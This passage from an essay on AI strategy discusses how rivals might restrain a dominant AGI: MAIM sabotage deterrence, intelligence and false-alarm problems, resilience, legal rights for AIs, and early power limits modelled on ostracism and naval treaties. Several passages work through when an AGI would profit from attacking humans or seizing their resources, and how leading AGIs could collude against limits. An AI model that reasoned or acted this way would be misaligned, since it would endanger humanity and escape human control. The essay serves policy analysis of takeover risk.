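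A treaty bot would also need enough force to stop the strongest party. But then nobody could resist the bot itself, much like Hobbes's sovereign. Bostrom and Shulman note that such systems could enforce tyranny as reliably as minority rights. Several separate enforcers would be safer, as long as they did not all share one flaw and the AGI could not become stronger than all of them combined.

### Sabotage and nuclear deterrence

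Rivals could enforce a limit themselves by threatening to wreck any project that got too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Nuclear weapons have come closer than anything else to making states as equally vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals. France has a few hundred warheads and Russia has several thousand, but Russia cannot safely attack France. Even if only 5% of 300 French warheads got through, Russia could lose 15 cities. Some French warheads are on submarines, so Russia could not count on destroying them first. No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war, although luck has probably helped. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles,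 and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm.

This equality covers only the states that have nuclear weapons and any allies they are willing to defend. It protects these states from conquest but doesn't give them a say in anyone else's decisions.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on sabotage before a rival can complete a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. States would start with mild measures and move on to cyberattacks or even physical attacks if the rival did not stop. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI systems did all the research needed to build their successors.

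According to Hendrycks and Khoja, researchers at the think tank RAND objected that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state would have to give up its project to comply, so it has little to lose by continuing and risking sabotage.

Suppose, for example, that a state would gain 100 from success and lose only the 10 it has invested if it failed. Racing is then worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above about 91%, because 100 × 0.09 is roughly equal to 10 × 0.91. If the state would instead lose 1,000 because failure would bring nuclear retaliation, a chance of retaliation of about 9% is enough to deter it.

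Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The others could then take stronger measures. This is a good answer as long as the others still have such measures available.

They would also have to know when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* notes that such plans assume there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that outsiders can do this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were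 surprised.

Even good spying would produce many false alarms. If 1 of 20 large projects is a real bid for dominance, and spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time, they can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 false ones. A state that acted on every alarm would hit a harmless project about two times out of three, but one that waited for better evidence might act too late to stop a real bid.

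Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM, and that inspections could reduce them. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They may be right, but their plan depends heavily on that estimate.

MAIM handles enforcement better than the delegates or the shared votes, because rivals act while they still can. But it requires every project to remain vulnerable to attack, and a leader has a strong reason to protect itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, which would be dangerously unstable.

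Some researchers would rather make attacks less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. They draw on what stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint.

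The nuclear comparison is awkward for data centres. Submarines made deterrence more stable because they protected each side's missiles while its cities remained exposed. A data centre fills both roles, as the source of a state's power and the thing its rivals threaten. Protecting it makes a surprise attack less tempting, but also takes away the rivals' means of holding back a state that is ahead.

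### Rights that make cooperation pay

The other rules mostly restrain AGIs, but a legal system could also give them something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to destroy or permanently disempower the other. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, all of which corporations already have. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that benefit both sides, giving each a reason to keep the other around.

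How well this works depends on how much the deals are worth to the AGI. Suppose that trade with humans brings an AGI 5 a year, and that each year there is a 90% chance that the trade will continue into the next. The trade will last ten years on average, so it is worth 5 × 10 = 50. If the AGI could gain 40 by attacking humans and taking what they own, it does better to trade. But if it becomes able to make most things itself with fewer resources, trade might bring it only 1 a year. The trade would then be worth 10, and the AGI would do better to attack.

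A country can gain from trade even if it is better than its partner at making everything, because it can concentrate on what it does best. An AGI with limited compute could gain from trading with humans for the same reason. But this shows only that trading with humans would be better for the AGI than ignoring them, and taking their land and power stations might be better still.

Rights could also help an AGI outgrow everyone else, because one that can own property can save its earnings and buy more chips. Salib and Goldstein's comparison with corporations is a warning, because a corporation has already outgrown the government that let it trade. In 1717 the Mughal emperor granted the English East India Company duty-free trade in Bengal. The company built up a private army, defeated Bengal's ruler in 1757 and took over tax collection there in 1765.

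Indian courts could not restrain the company after that, but the British Parliament passed laws to regulate it from 1773 and took over its territories in 1858. Indians still had no share of power, because Parliament ruled them without their consent. The case shows that legal rights keep a powerful trader in check only where some government is still stronger than the trader. An AGI that was stronger than every government would keep its contracts only as long as it found them profitable.

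### Limits set while agents are still equal

None of these rules would bind an agent that had already outgrown everyone else. The best reply is that rough equals could adopt limits early enough to keep any of them from getting that far. The others would then only have to enforce the limits against an agent slightly stronger than each of them, and together they would be much stronger than it.

How long the other AGIs have to stop one that breaks a rule against growing too strong depends on how fast it grows. Suppose four AGIs start out equal, but one doubles in strength every 6 months and the others every 12, and the rule is that none may become more than 1.5 times as strong as any other. The fastest-growing AGI breaks the rule after about 7 months. By Lanchester's square law, the others then have about two and a half months before it can defeat them one at a time, and about a year before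 it can match all three together. If it doubled every month instead, these periods would shrink to about one week and about one month.

The Athenians had a rule of this kind, called ostracism. Once a year, they could vote to hold one, and citizens then wrote down the name of a man to exile. If at least 6,000 took part, the man with the most votes had to leave for ten years, even if he had committed no crime. Aristotle wrote that democracies used ostracism against men who seemed too powerful because of their wealth, friends or influence. It worked because the citizens acted while the man was still one citizen among many. It ended badly in about 416 BC, when two leading politicians, Nicias and Alcibiades, combined their supporters to exile a lesser rival. Leading AGIs could likewise agree to enforce a limit against everyone except themselves.

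States have also tried to fix their relative strength by treaty. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so each government could be fairly confident that the others were keeping to the limit. Even so, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the others did not stop it. An AGI could probably break a limit faster and more secretly, so its rivals would need inspectors and the will to act on their findings.

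Rough equals have a good reason to accept limits, because none of them knows who would win a race. If four AGIs are equally likely to win everything, each has a 25% chance. An AGI that considered a quarter of the world's resources 90% as good as having them all would much prefer a guaranteed quarter to that gamble. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that most humans would have similar preferences, because advanced AI could create so much wealth that even a tiny share would satisfy them. But an AGI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would be indifferent between a guaranteed quarter and a 25% chance of everything. It would choose to race as soon as it thought its chances were slightly better than the others'.

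For now, companies and governments would have to agree on the limits, since they control the chips. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise any automated army or police force from the beginning, so that none of them can use it for a coup. By Epoch AI's estimates, the leading American developers had similar enough amounts of compute at the end of 2025 that any of them could still catch up with the others. But a company that expects its AI to speed up its research may believe that it is about to win, and would then have little reason to agree to limits.
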